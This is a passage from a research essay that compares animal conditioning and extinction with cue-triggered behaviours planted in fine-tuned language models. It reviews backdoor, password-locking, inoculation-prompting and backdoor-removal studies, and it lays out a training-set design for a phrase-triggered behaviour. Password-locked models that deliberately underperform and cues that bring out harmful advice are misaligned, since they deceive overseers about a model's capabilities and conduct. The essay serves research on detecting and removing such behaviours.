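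Additive effects can look even more like a gate. If the baseline log-odds of answering in French are −14 and the cue and question each add 8, the model answers in French 0.25% of the time with either one alone and 88% with both. A researcher who collected a hundred answers for each prompt would probably see French only when both were present. Collecting more answers helps, but estimating log-odds near −6 as precisely as a hundred answers do near −2 takes about 4,300 answers.

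In animals, the best evidence that a cue is a modulator is that it affects the targets of other modulators but not an ordinary target. Because of this floor on the rates, a direct trigger can produce the same pattern. Car-repair questions may have acquired some tendency toward French because they sometimes came with French answers. Suppose that without a cue, the log-odds of a French answer are −4 for car-repair questions and −10 for budget questions, and that the first phrase is a direct trigger that adds 6 to both. The rate of French answers then rises from 1.8% to 88% for car repair but only from 0.005% to 1.8% for budgets.

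The ceiling causes the opposite problem. If a request already gets a French response 98.2% of the time (log-odds of 4), a cue that adds 4 to the log-odds raises the rate to only 99.97%. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the cue doesn't work on that request.

Averaging rates over different questions can mislead in much the same way. Suppose two gardening questions have log-odds of −8 and 0 without the cue, and the cue adds 4 to each. The average rate rises from 25% to 50%, which is an increase of only 1.1 in log-odds. Calculating the log-odds for each question before averaging gives the correct increase of 4.

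Log-odds also make it hard to distinguish a direct trigger from the lowered threshold that Rescorla proposed. A cue that made French easier to evoke with any request would add the same amount to the log-odds every time, as a trigger would. A request with no tendency to evoke French would separate the two, but a language model gives almost every answer a probability above zero.

A model may not combine cue and request on the log-odds scale, so a small interaction in log-odds is weak evidence. A reversal is much stronger evidence. If a cue makes French more likely for gardening requests and less likely for car repair requests, no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates can make its effect additive.

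### Using probabilities instead of counting answers

A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can avoid much of this problem. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a score z, called a *logit*, for every token it could produce. The probabilities are proportional to exp(z), so for a French and an English first word,

ln(p_French / p_English) = z_French − z_English

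This difference gives the log-odds between the two words without sampling, even if the French word has a probability of one in a million. Kulumba and colleagues chose a language-switching backdoor for their study of a model's internals partly because this measure is continuous and the behavior is harmless.

For the fixed sentence, the researcher can instead supply a complete English answer to a budget question and measure the probability that the sentence comes next. Using the same answer with and without the cue keeps any French the cue brings out from affecting the measurement.

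Harmful behavior is harder to measure with token probabilities because it can take many forms. One option is to write a harmful and a harmless answer to the same question, add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each, and compare the difference with and without the cue. The result applies only to those two answers, which the model might never write. Probabilities measured at the start of an answer can also miss a later switch from English to French. Token probabilities therefore work best alongside sampled answers.

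If the researcher can only sample answers, adjusting the strength of the fine-tuning may keep the rates away from floor and ceiling. Wang and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning update by a factor between 0 and 1, though their goal was to make their medical models more like the original model. In one model with an age bias, the biased answer appeared 72% of the time at full strength and 74% to 76% of the time with factors down to 0.8. At 0.6 or less, the rate fell below their threshold for successful training. In the French experiment, testing several factors could bring different requests into the middle range, but the researcher would have to compare requests at the same factor.

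### Controls

The untuned model should get every prompt, including those with the cue. In its work on inoculation, Anthropic gave the untuned model the inoculation prompts, along with neutral and irrelevant prompts for comparison.

A second control model should learn from the same requests and cues, but with ordinary English answers throughout. If the phrase still changes that model's behavior, the cause is something other than the pairing with French, perhaps familiarity with odd phrases in system prompts.

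A neutral system prompt of similar length is a better comparison for a system-prompt cue than no system prompt at all. Riché and Warncke warn that the special markers around a system prompt can become a cue, even if the prompt's wording varies during training, in which case removing the whole prompt would remove two cues at once. They also suggest using separate prompts for the baseline, the intervention and the evaluation, so that every comparison involves a similar change from training.

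When a cue has meaning, paraphrases and negations help show whether the model responds to its wording or its meaning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* offers a good set of 16 conditions. They are the original prompt, two paraphrases, three negations, three prompts that share its keywords, two with the same structure, two on related subjects, two irrelevant prompts, and no system prompt. In most settings, the researchers asked 50 questions once under each condition, which is enough to detect a common behavior but not one that appears 0.25% of the time.

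Each topic and each phrase should change roles between training runs. Gardening may already be more closely associated with French than household budgets are, and one phrase may be easier to learn than another. If gardening is the target in some runs and the separately trained topic in others, such differences should largely cancel out.

Each training run also needs a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. Ten thousand answers from one model are still evidence about only one training run. The main comparisons in *Don't Inoculate Everything* used three runs, which can reveal a large difference but are too few to estimate reliably how often training produces a trigger rather than a modulator.

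Researchers need to check the tests on models whose type of control is fairly certain. To make a trigger, they can train a model to answer every kind of request in French after a particular phrase. To make the cue interact with the topic, they can train another model with two phrases. After the first phrase, it answers gardening questions in French and car repair questions in English, and after the second it does the reverse. If the tests can't distinguish these two models, their results on the original model are weak evidence.

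Retraining needs its own control, because further fine-tuning can disturb a behavior whatever the examples contain. Retraining on the same number of unrelated requests without the cue phrase would show how large this effect is. It also helps to leave some kinds of unrelated request out of the retraining data and test the model on them afterward. If the phrase still produces French answers to those requests, the model has only learned exceptions for the requests in the retraining data, and French answers to gardening questions are not evidence that the phrase is a modulator.

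### Studies that ran parts of the experiment

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) came closest to forcing an interaction. They trained models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, which taught the model to recognize the right one.

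In one version, each subject had its own password, and a password for the wrong subject was also paired with weak answers. No additive learner can solve this, just as none can solve the animal task with two cues and two targets, so complete success would prove an interaction. The models did worse with the right password, and better without one, than models with a single password for all subjects. The difference was greatest when the subjects were hard to tell apart, as with mathematics problems grouped by difficulty. The main comparison was between the right password and no password, so it doesn't show how reliably the models gave weak answers when given another subject's password.

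The researchers then tried to restore good answers without using any password. Fine-tuning on 512 correct solutions from one subject usually restored performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password, although the results varied on a test of general knowledge. The training seems to have increased the models' general tendency to answer well. If the passwords had controlled entirely separate links, we would expect training on one subject to leave the others locked. The result is weaker evidence about the passwords themselves, because the researchers tested the models without them.

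The locking also spread to a subject that the researchers left out of the password training. Fine-tuning on good solutions from that subject was no more efficient than if they had locked it explicitly. But further training can weaken a lock for reasons unrelated to the cue. In two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak answers slightly improved the models' accuracy, which is a good reason to include a retraining control.

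*Don't Inoculate Everything* describes a test that crosses two cues, a request for a trait and a password. The researchers trained models to show an unwanted trait, such as writing in capitals, when the system prompt both asked for it and contained a made-up password. When the prompt made the same request with a wrong password or none, the training answers did not show the trait. In all five settings, the correct password produced much more of the trait than any alternative. In some settings, however, it also brought out part of the trait with a neutral prompt that didn't ask for it.

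That last result would be surprising if the password only modulated the response to the original prompt. It fits a partial trigger, or a compound cue whose effect generalizes. Simple addition could also produce the whole pattern if the prompt and the password each add to the log-odds and the rate is high only when both are present. The models had seen no training examples with the correct password and a neutral prompt, so they had not been trained to withhold the trait in that case.

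A similar problem affects *trojans*, which are backdoors in image classifiers. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), researchers wanted a trigger patch to cause an error only on images from a particular source class, so they also put the patch on images from other classes during training. Some models had four triggers, each with its own source class and wrong answer. Such training prevents the patch from working by itself, but it doesn't prove that the patch and source class interact in log-odds. As in the example with a baseline of −14, each could add an amount that is too small alone but sufficient when combined with the other.

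*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* provides the clearest evidence that suppressing one cue can suppress others. To remove a cue, the researchers inserted it after 25 to 50 words in 1% of new training texts and left the original continuation unchanged. Twenty training steps were enough to suppress the chosen cue and often several others. The same training without any cues left all eight working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect.

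Removing one cue weakened some cues more than others. Removing the cues for language, sentiment or letter case hardly affected the two cues for fixed sentences, but removing the fixed-sentence cues had some effect on other cues. The more a removal changed the model's activations in the way that removing another cue directly did, the more it weakened that other cue. The rank correlation between this similarity and the loss of effect averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in four Llama and Qwen models. In Gaperon-8B, which had learned its French and German cues during pretraining, removing either language cue disabled the other and weakened a cue for lowercase letters that researchers had added later.

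This is transfer of ignoring a cue rather than transfer of a cue to another target. All eight cues had the same form, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore strings of three odd words. The second cue in the French experiment can help detect such general learning. If the second phrase stops working with car repair after retraining on the first, the model has probably learned something general about such phrases. The loss of French in gardening answers would then be poor evidence that the first phrase was a direct trigger.

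A fast way to weaken a cue is to train the model to give the same answers when the cue is present as it gives when the cue is absent. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* reports that one round of such training in three models reduced the rate of harmful answers under an inoculation prompt from 28.9–40.4% to near zero. This training could distinguish a trigger from a modulator only if its requests differed in kind from those in the test.

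In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one cue to make a model refuse harmful requests and others to set its style, reveal its identity or unlock medical answers. For each task, they fine-tuned four models on 200 examples with the cue and 200 without it. When each model had only one cue, the behavior appeared in an average of 97% of answers with the cue and less than 2% without it.

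They also trained models with all four cues. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the cues kept their effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the cue for medical access became much less reliable, though even alone it had worked only 82% of the time. Cues can evidently compete, so the French experiment should include models with only one phrase. The published rates are for each cue with its own task. Swapping the cues between tasks would test transfer without further training.

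## Training conditions that make a behavior depend on a cue

How an experimenter arranges training trials largely determines whether a light becomes a trigger or a modulator for a rat. Developers make similar choices when they decide which training examples contain a cue and what the other examples look like. Several recent experiments have varied these choices and show what makes a behavior depend on a cue, but none tested whether the cue became a trigger or a modulator.

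### What makes a cue a modulator in animals

Holland's laboratory separately varied the intervals between a light, a tone and food. Fraser and Holland report that the interval between light and tone mattered most. As it lengthened, the light became a stronger modulator, regardless of the delay between tone and food, and the light's own link to food weakened. An empty gap between light and tone strengthened modulation further, although a gap before food usually slows ordinary conditioning. Longer pauses between trials also favored modulation in lever-pressing tasks.

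These findings don't always hold. In pigeons, a gap between the cue and the target had mixed effects, and Rescorla found that a cue could become a modulator even when it started at the same time as the target.

When a light cue and a target sound came on together, rats learned the light as a trigger if the sound was moderately loud, but as a modulator if it was very loud. The very loud sound presumably became linked to food so quickly that the light could form little direct link of its own. Using a cue and target from the same sense instead slowed the learning of modulation when the cue came first.

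The cue must also predict food better than the target does. Holland gave rats food on the same share of trials with light and tone as with the tone alone, and found no sign of modulation whether that share was 25%, 50% or 75%. A light also failed to become a modulator when food always followed the tone, with or without the light. In most experiments it also failed when the tone always came with the light, which left the rats no unrewarded tones for comparison. Bonardi found an exception in 1992, and some experiments suggest that an animal's surroundings can act as a modulator without such comparison trials.

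A cue can become a modulator without being a reliable sign of food by itself. In Holland's experiments, the target followed 25% to 100% of the cue's appearances, and the cue became an equally good modulator throughout that range.

### Pretraining and Rescorla's rule

Pairing the target with food before the main training helped the cue become a modulator, considerably in pigeons and slightly in rats. When Holland tried this with a light as the cue and a sound as the target, both starting at the same time, it helped only if the sound was loud. With a quieter sound, the light still became a trigger.

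Pairing the cue with food beforehand had the opposite effect. Rescorla traced this to blocking in experiments with pigeons. If the cue already predicts food, the target does not become associated with food, so the cue has no association to modulate. When he also pretrained the target, the cue readily became a modulator.

Holland and Rescorla explained such results differently. Holland suspected that animals learn to treat a cue as a modulator when they perceive the target and food as a unit, separate from the cue. Gaps and differences between the cue and target would encourage this. Rescorla proposed the simpler rule that a cue becomes a modulator whenever the target becomes linked to food faster than the cue does.

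Rescorla's explanation depends on inhibition. Suppose a loud tone quickly acquires an excitatory strength of 0.8. When the tone then comes without food, the rat must learn 0.8 of inhibition to stop responding. A quiet tone that had reached only 0.2 would need only 0.2. He argues that a light becomes a modulator when food follows it in the presence of a strongly inhibitory target, so a light trained with the loud tone should become a stronger modulator.

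The rule explains the effects of a loud or pretrained target. It also explains the effect of timing, because a light that comes long before the food gains strength slowly. Holland's result with the quieter target fits the rule poorly. Pretraining should have given that target plenty of excitation, and therefore plenty of inhibition later, but the light did not become a modulator. Fraser and Holland conclude that the exact conditions remain unsettled.

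### Counterparts in fine-tuning data

| Condition favoring a modulator in animals | Possible counterpart in fine-tuning | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone, without food | The same kind of request without the cue, with an ordinary answer | Makes behavior depend more on the cue |
| Cue more informative than the target | A label that matches the answer, compared with a shuffled label | Only the matching label gains control |
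| Gap between cue and target | Unrelated text between cue and request | None |
| Dissimilar cue and target | A tag in the system prompt, compared with a theme within the request | None |
| Loud or pretrained target | Teaching the behavior for one kind of request before adding the cue | None |
| Long pauses between trials | No clear counterpart | None |

Even the first two rows show only that a cue gains control over a behavior, not whether it triggers or modulates that behavior. Any claim here about which kind of control would result is conjecture.

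Unrelated text between the cue and the request may matter little, because a model can draw on a distant word directly, while a rat has only a fading memory of the light. Dissimilarity between the cue and the request may matter more. A fish theme is part of the request itself, so a model could easily learn the two as a compound, while a tag in the system prompt stays the same as requests change.

Rescorla's rule suggests an experiment that varies the order of training. A developer could first teach a model to answer all gardening questions in French, then train it to do so only when a certain phrase is present. If the rule carries over to language models, the phrase should become a modulator. If the developer instead first taught the model to use French after the phrase for all kinds of requests, the phrase should become a trigger. Nobody appears to have compared the two orders.

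### Examples without the cue

*Don't Inoculate Everything* gives the most detailed evidence on contrast examples. Its training answers combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French with capital letters, or technical vocabulary with reckless financial advice. Ordinary inoculation adds a request for the unwanted trait to every example, while *stratified* inoculation adds it only to answers that show the trait. It gives different prompts to clean answers, which show only the wanted trait.

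In a typical setting, 3,750 of 5,000 training examples had both traits and the inoculation prompt. The other 1,250 were 250 clean answers, each repeated five times. The prompts for the clean answers fell into four roughly equal groups: ordinary assistant prompts, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite behavior, and instructions to disobey the inoculation prompt.

The researchers then measured how strongly the unwanted trait appeared under six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for it. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100. Ordinary inoculation used the same 250 clean answers, but without repetition and with the inoculation prompt.

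| Unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Training on clean answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Reckless financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Repeating the clean answers under ordinary inoculation also helped, but less, so the change of prompt accounts for part of the benefit. Stratified inoculation also reduced the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions, from 28.5% to 12.6% after training on financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% after sports advice, and from 29.3% to 10.6% after medical advice.

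Contrast examples can make a behavior strongly conditional. In one variation, the researchers trained models on data in which 90% of the examples paired the inoculation prompt with French answers in capitals, and the other 10% paired other prompts with ordinary English answers. Under a standard assistant prompt, these models scored 2 out of 100 for French, no more than before training. When the answers in that 10% were in French instead, the models scored 69. The contrast made the French depend on the context too, although the inoculation prompt mentioned only capitals.

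Mistakes in the contrast examples make the behavior depend less on the cue. When the researchers replaced 5% of the clean answers with answers showing the unwanted trait, the average score without a request for the trait rose from 22.4 to 29.7. Replacing half of them raised it to 58.9. This resembles the animal experiments in which food sometimes followed the target alone, which made the cue less informative.

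The opposite mistake, putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt, did much less damage. Even when half the answers were clean, the average score was 20.1. But as the share of clean answers rose to 50%, the inoculation prompt elicited the unwanted trait less, roughly in proportion.

### Varied and fixed wording

Contrast examples can create a cue of their own if they all use the same prompt. In a test that did not repeat the clean answers, pairing every contrast example with "You are a helpful assistant" left the score for capitals at 28.9, hardly below the 31.4 of ordinary inoculation. Varied prompts lowered it to 9.8. For poetic style, the single prompt made the result worse, raising the score from 19.8 to 29.8, while varied prompts gave 24.4. Varied prompts made little difference for flattery and no clear difference for medical advice.

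A likely explanation is that a fixed prompt gives the model two equally good signals for when to write in capitals. The inoculation prompt always accompanies capitals, and the assistant prompt always accompanies their absence. The model could learn to write in capitals *unless* it sees the assistant prompt, which amounts to feature-negative training. It would then write in capitals again under an unfamiliar prompt. Varied prompts make this rule harder to learn because they have little in common except the absence of the cue.

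Rewording an inoculation prompt many times often lets a behavior spread beyond the prompt, as Riché and Warncke found, because the model has no fixed phrase to rely on. But the meaning the rewordings share can still serve as a cue, as it did with the varied classroom requests in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. A developer who wants a narrow cue should therefore probably keep its wording fixed and vary everything in the contrast examples.

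### Near misses and joint conditions

One of the four groups of contrast prompts consisted of instructions to disobey the inoculation prompt, which are near misses because they contain that whole prompt. Leaving out this group raised the average score for unwanted traits by 2.0 points, the largest increase of the four. Leaving out requests for the opposite behavior raised it by 1.5 points. Leaving out ordinary assistant prompts or unrelated facts had no clear effect. The differences are small, partly because prompts from the remaining groups replaced those left out.

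Near misses should matter more when a behavior requires two conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a backdoor that makes the model favor redistribution of wealth only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. If the ordinary training examples contained neither condition, either one alone would predict the behavior perfectly. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, two equally noticeable conditions would each end with a strength of 0.5, and either alone would produce half the response. Near misses that contain only one condition would expose this error.

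The researchers trained a reference model to match the backdoored model's activations on ordinary prompts, then measured how far the two models differed on other prompts. By one measure, prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. The separation was much greater for a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, where the scores were 204 and 3.7. Joint conditions may be harder for a model to separate from their near misses, but this is only one example. The scores measure activations, not behavior, and testing whether the near misses were necessary would require a comparison model trained without them.

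### A password with a missing cell

Stratified inoculation also has the password-locked variant described earlier, in which the training answers show the unwanted trait only when the prompt both asks for it and contains a made-up word, "dziew". In most settings, the 5,000 training examples were divided as follows:

| Prompt | Correct password | Wrong password | No password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | 3,750 with the trait | 281 clean | 93 clean |
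| Other prompts | None | 657 clean | 219 clean |

The empty cell may explain why the password brought out part of the trait by itself in some settings. With a neutral prompt, adding the password raised the score for flattery from 24.1 to 45.7 and for poetic style from 14.4 to 29.9, but it had no such effect for capitals. Putting clean examples in the empty cell might prevent this, but the study did not test it.

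Rates of harmful answers to general questions show how the two cues combine:

| Test prompt | Financial advice | Sports advice | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no password | 11.0% | 2.7% | 12.2% |
| Neutral with password | 15.6% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| Inoculation prompt, no password | 13.6% | 2.4% | 14.6% |
| Inoculation prompt with password | 76.8% | 49.6% | 71.0% |

If the two cues' effects added in log-odds, the combination would produce the behavior at rates of about 19%, 3% and 29%. The actual rates are far higher, by 2.6, 3.6 and 1.8 in log-odds. Addition therefore explains the password's effect poorly here, and the results favor a modulator or a compound of the two cues.

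However, these rates are averages over 48 questions. If a few questions produced most of the harmful answers under every prompt, they could hide the separate effects of the password and the inoculation prompt on the other questions. Rates for each question would show whether the interaction is real.

The wrong passwords in training were unrelated words and fragments of words, not variations on "dziew". Most variations, including the word in capitals, still failed to bring out the trait. The clearest exception was "[dziew]", which gave an average flattery score of 39.6, though results varied widely between training runs (95% interval 21 to 68). Including near-miss spellings among the wrong passwords might have prevented this response to "[dziew]".

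### A label that carries information

Holland's rats did not learn to use a light as a modulator when food was equally likely with and without it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, although they were not studying conditioning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted answers. Some models saw a label that correctly described each answer's slant, some saw shuffled labels, and others saw no labels. At test time, they used the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training.

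The models trained with correct labels were even-handed on 64.8% of pairs of opposing political questions. Those trained with shuffled labels scored 49.4% and those trained without labels scored 49.8%, so uninformative labels made almost no difference. The original model scored 82.0%, so correct labels prevented only part of the drop in even-handedness.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct checked users' answers to simple sums. Training rewarded agreement with wrong answers to varying degrees, and a label stated the degree. When tested with a label for a strict evaluator, models trained with correct labels accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels and 47.9% for models trained without labels. But only six of the nine training runs learned to use the correct labels, and the other three kept agreeing with users.

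An informative cue can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient to produce it. The experiments support the animal findings only in part, because a shuffled label can't become a useful modulator or a useful trigger. Harris and colleagues would have to test the correct label on requests with no slant or agreement to change to learn whether it became a modulator.

### Giving an invented token a meaning first

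*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* comes closest to pretraining the cue. The researchers added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents were about AI systems that misbehave in a special mode named by the token and behave well outside it. The researchers later fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the token in every system prompt.

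When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved in 17% of broader tests. For a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but without the earlier documents, the rates were 49% and 41%. The prompts alone did not reduce misbehavior, so the model first had to learn what the token meant. This is the result expected from blocking if the documents had already linked the token to misbehavior.

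The boundary was leaky, though. The researchers tried prompts that placed the assistant in an ordinary English "mode" and did not contain the token:

| Test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No mode | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%. The fine-tuning therefore turned the English words into cues, and "quarantine" brought risky advice back to about the level of the model without the documents. In models trained by reinforcement learning, other synonyms and negated prompts often had similar effects. An invented token starts with no meaning, but the documents that give it one also connect it to ordinary words.

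Training on more documents did not reliably confine the misbehavior to the special mode. In a separate series of models, risky advice fell to 26% with 300 million tokens of documents but rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. The researchers suspect that the model learned the descriptions of misbehavior better than the statement that it belongs only in the special mode. If so, each document is a poor contrast example, because it puts the misbehavior and its restriction in the same text.

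The documents' meaning also explained only part of the effect. Documents in which the special mode made an assistant talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced misbehavior, but by less. The method worked poorly in a smaller model and unevenly in a larger one.

Formatting instructions also became an accidental cue when the researchers rewarded models for giving risky advice and following those instructions in the same answer. Adding formatting instructions to the test questions then increased misbehavior in models trained with the invented token, but hardly changed it in models trained with ordinary inoculation prompts. The researchers suggest that the ordinary prompt already accounts for the harm, so the format becomes only weakly associated with it, which again fits the logic of blocking.

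In rats and pigeons, pairing the cue alone with food beforehand interfered with modulation. By analogy, training on documents that link a cue token to misbehavior should make the token more likely to trigger misbehavior directly. This is conjecture. A simple first test would be to present the token with requests that have no learned link to harm.

### A dataset, cell by cell

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer gardening questions in French only when the system prompt contains the phrase "copper lantern Thursday". The training set might look like this:

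| Cell | Examples | Answer | If the phrase is a trigger | If the phrase is a modulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase with gardening | 1,000 | French | Links the phrase to French | Links gardening to French, with the phrase as the condition |
| Gardening alone | 1,000 | English | Keeps gardening from getting the credit | Keeps the link inactive without the phrase |
| Phrase with other requests | 500 | English | Contradicts the trigger and weakens it | Agrees with what the model has learned |
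| "Copper lantern Friday" with gardening | 500 | English | Narrows the trigger to the exact phrase | Narrows the condition to the exact phrase |

The cue-alone cell should contain varied requests, so that the model doesn't just learn exceptions for a few topics. The near-miss phrases should come with gardening questions, because with other requests the model could answer in English based on the topic and learn nothing about the phrase.

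Only the cue-alone cell distinguishes strongly between the two readings. Without it, a plain additive learner can give the phrase a strength of 1 and gardening 0, which fits the first two cells perfectly. Leaving the near misses aside, adding k examples of the phrase with other requests lowers the phrase's strength to

V_phrase = 500 / (500 + k)

The Rescorla–Wagner changes balance at this value if the other requests have no strength of their own. With k = 500, the phrase ends at 0.5 and gardening at 0.25. The response is then 0.75 to the two together (target 1), 0.5 to the phrase with other requests (target 0), and 0.25 to gardening alone (target 0). With only 100 examples of the phrase with other requests, the phrase would keep a strength of 0.83, so using few such examples would leave it able to trigger most of the response on its own. A language model can fit the data better than this,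 but how many examples it would need is unknown.

Even a perfect score on all four cells wouldn't prove that the phrase is a modulator, because additive effects on the log-odds can look like a gate. To rule this out, the developer could add 500 car-repair questions without the phrase, answered in French, and 500 with the phrase, answered in English. The phrase would then have to make French more likely for gardening and less likely for car repair. A model that learned this could still be using compounds of phrase and topic, so the developer would need transfer tests with new topics to look for a modulator.

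## Extinction and the removal of conditional behaviors

A developer may find that a phrase brings out harmful answers from a model, fine-tune the model on good answers, and see the harmful ones disappear. The model is then in a similar state to a rat that has stopped responding to a tone after many trials without food. Psychologists know that the rat retains some of what it learned, because they can bring the response back without pairing the tone with food again.

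### How an extinguished response returns

In 1983, Bouton and King paired a tone with shock in one chamber, context A. They then presented the tone without shock, to some rats in A and to others in an equally familiar chamber, B. Both groups lost their fear in much the same way. When the experimenters tested all the rats in A, those that had gone through extinction there still showed little fear, but the others were afraid again. Nelson, Lombas and Léon, in *Appetitive conditioning is not context specific when learned during extinction*, use this experiment to introduce *renewal*, the return of an extinguished response when the context changes. Psychologists name its three designs after the sequence of contexts:

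| Design | Conditioning | Extinction | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | Context A | Context B | Context A |
| ABC | Context A | Context B | Context C |
| AAB | Context A | Context A | Context B |

In an ABA design, the response might return because context A reminds the animal of the original learning. That reminder can't explain why the response also returns in ABC and AAB designs, where the test takes place somewhere the animal has never received food or shock. Leaving the extinction context must be enough to bring back some of the response. In *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, Campese, Brannigan and LeDoux (2021) used all three designs with rats trained to avoid an unpleasant outcome, and found more avoidance outside the extinction context than inside it.

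The original learning usually carries over to a new context much better than extinction does. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (2020), rats that had learned a signal for sugar or alcohol in one chamber responded to it just as much in another.

Too little extinction doesn't fully explain renewal. Baeyens, Vansteenwegen and colleagues, in *Extinction and renewal of Pavlovian modulation in human sequential Feature Positive discrimination* (2005), cite an experiment in which renewal occurred after 84 extinction trials, although conditioning had taken only eight. But Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues point out in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* (2006) that the renewed response is weaker than the response in animals that never went through extinction. Some of what an animal learns in extinction therefore carries over to other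 places, or some of the original learning is lost.

The response can also return after a delay, which is called *spontaneous recovery*. Bouton and colleagues treat the passage of time as another change of context. As evidence, they report that showing a brief visual signal from the extinction sessions just before the test reduces both spontaneous recovery and renewal. A delay and a new place together also bring back more of the response than either does alone.

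In *reinstatement*, the experimenter presents the shock alone after extinction, and the animal fears the tone again. This happens only if the shock occurs where the animal will be tested, and it fails if the animal then spends a long time there without shock. Here the context does seem to work through its own link to shock, but that link has little effect on fear of a tone that has never gone through extinction.

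A few new pairings of tone and shock can also restore the response quickly. Bouton and colleagues suggest that a recent pairing is part of the original context, because most pairings in training had followed other pairings. To test this, they included occasional pairings during extinction, so that a recent pairing no longer signaled that more would follow. The response then returned more slowly. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), a review, concludes that extinction depends mostly on new inhibitory learning and not on erasing the original learning.

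### What the extinction context does

Bouton and King tested whether renewal occurs because the extinction chamber becomes a signal for safety. On this explanation, if the tone has a strength of 1 and the chamber acquires −1, they cancel out, and the fear returns when the rat leaves. The chamber should then also reduce fear of anything else linked to shock. Bouton and King paired a light with shock and tested it in chamber B. Rats whose fear of the tone had been extinguished there lost their fear of the light no faster than other rats.

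Bouton therefore proposed that the extinction context is a negative occasion setter. After extinction, the tone has both an excitatory and an inhibitory link to shock, and the inhibitory link works only when the tone and the extinction context are both present. He compared the tone to an ambiguous word whose meaning depends on its setting. If the excitatory link has a strength of 1 and the inhibitory link has a strength of −1, the response to the tone is 0 in the extinction chamber and 1 elsewhere. The light has no inhibitory link, so the response to it is 1 in both places.

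Darby and Pearce suggested another explanation, in which the missing shock surprises the animal and draws its attention to the chamber, so that the tone and chamber together become an inhibitory compound cue. Nelson, Lombas and Léon argue that some of this inhibition should carry over to the light in the same chamber, which Bouton and King did not find. By Pearce's similarity formula, however, the light and chamber share one of two elements with the tone and chamber, so only a quarter of the inhibition would carry over, which an experiment could easily miss.

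Neither account explains why the later learning depends more on context than the earlier learning. One clue comes from a 2007 experiment in which people learned what happened after using garden products from a particular nursery. Some participants learned that a product led to insects, and later that it led to both insects and weeds. They applied this knowledge just as readily at a different nursery. Others learned that the product had stopped leading to insects and now led only to weeds, and this second lesson depended strongly on the nursery. Later learning therefore seems to depend on context more because it contradicts earlier learning than because it comes second.

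Rosas and Callejas-Aguilera proposed that such contradictions make people and animals attend to the context, so that everything they learn there becomes tied to it. Nelson, Lombas and Léon tested this with rats that learned about a tone during the same sessions in which a flashing light stopped bringing food. In a new chamber, these rats generally responded more to the tone than rats without the extinction experience, the opposite of the prediction. In a 2026 article, Anselme and Güntürkün still list the importance of context among the open questions about extinction.

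The context may also work differently when an animal's own action brings the reward. Trask, Thrailkill and Bouton (2017), in *Occasion setting, inhibition, and the contextual control of extinction*, argue that the context can be an occasion setter after Pavlovian extinction. But when pressing a lever stops bringing food, the extinction context may directly inhibit the lever press, and the original context may directly excite it. Fine-tuning is arguably closer to the lever-press case, because it directly changes which answers a model gives.

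Experiments with people have challenged both explanations. *Extinction may not result in occasion setting* (Nelson, Balea and colleagues) describes three experiments, and *Failure of transfer of occasion setting between extinction contexts*, apparently another report of the same work, explains the design. Participants learned about a stimulus in context A, went through extinction with it in B, and were tested in C. Some had also gone through extinction with a different stimulus in C. If that had made C a negative occasion setter, C should have reduced their response to the first stimulus, but the response returned just as strongly as in the other participants. C also did not reduce the response to a stimulus that had never gone through extinction, so it did not seem to be inhibitory.

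*Extinction Contexts Fail to Transfer Control* (2020) reports four similar experiments. In three, participants judged which foods would cause stomach trouble in various restaurants, and in the fourth they played a shooting game set in different galaxies. Again, the researchers found no sign that an extinction context acted as an occasion setter or an inhibitor. However, a 2013 study cited in *Stable Individual Differences in Occasion Setting* found that extinction made the context inhibitory in people.

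The failures of transfer are better evidence against inhibition than against occasion setting. An inhibitor should affect every stimulus linked to the outcome, whereas occasion setters often fail to affect a new target, even an extinguished one. The failures are also consistent with learning about a compound of one particular stimulus and context. But the response did return in a new context, and developers have to worry about that whatever the mechanism.

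### Extinguishing a modulator

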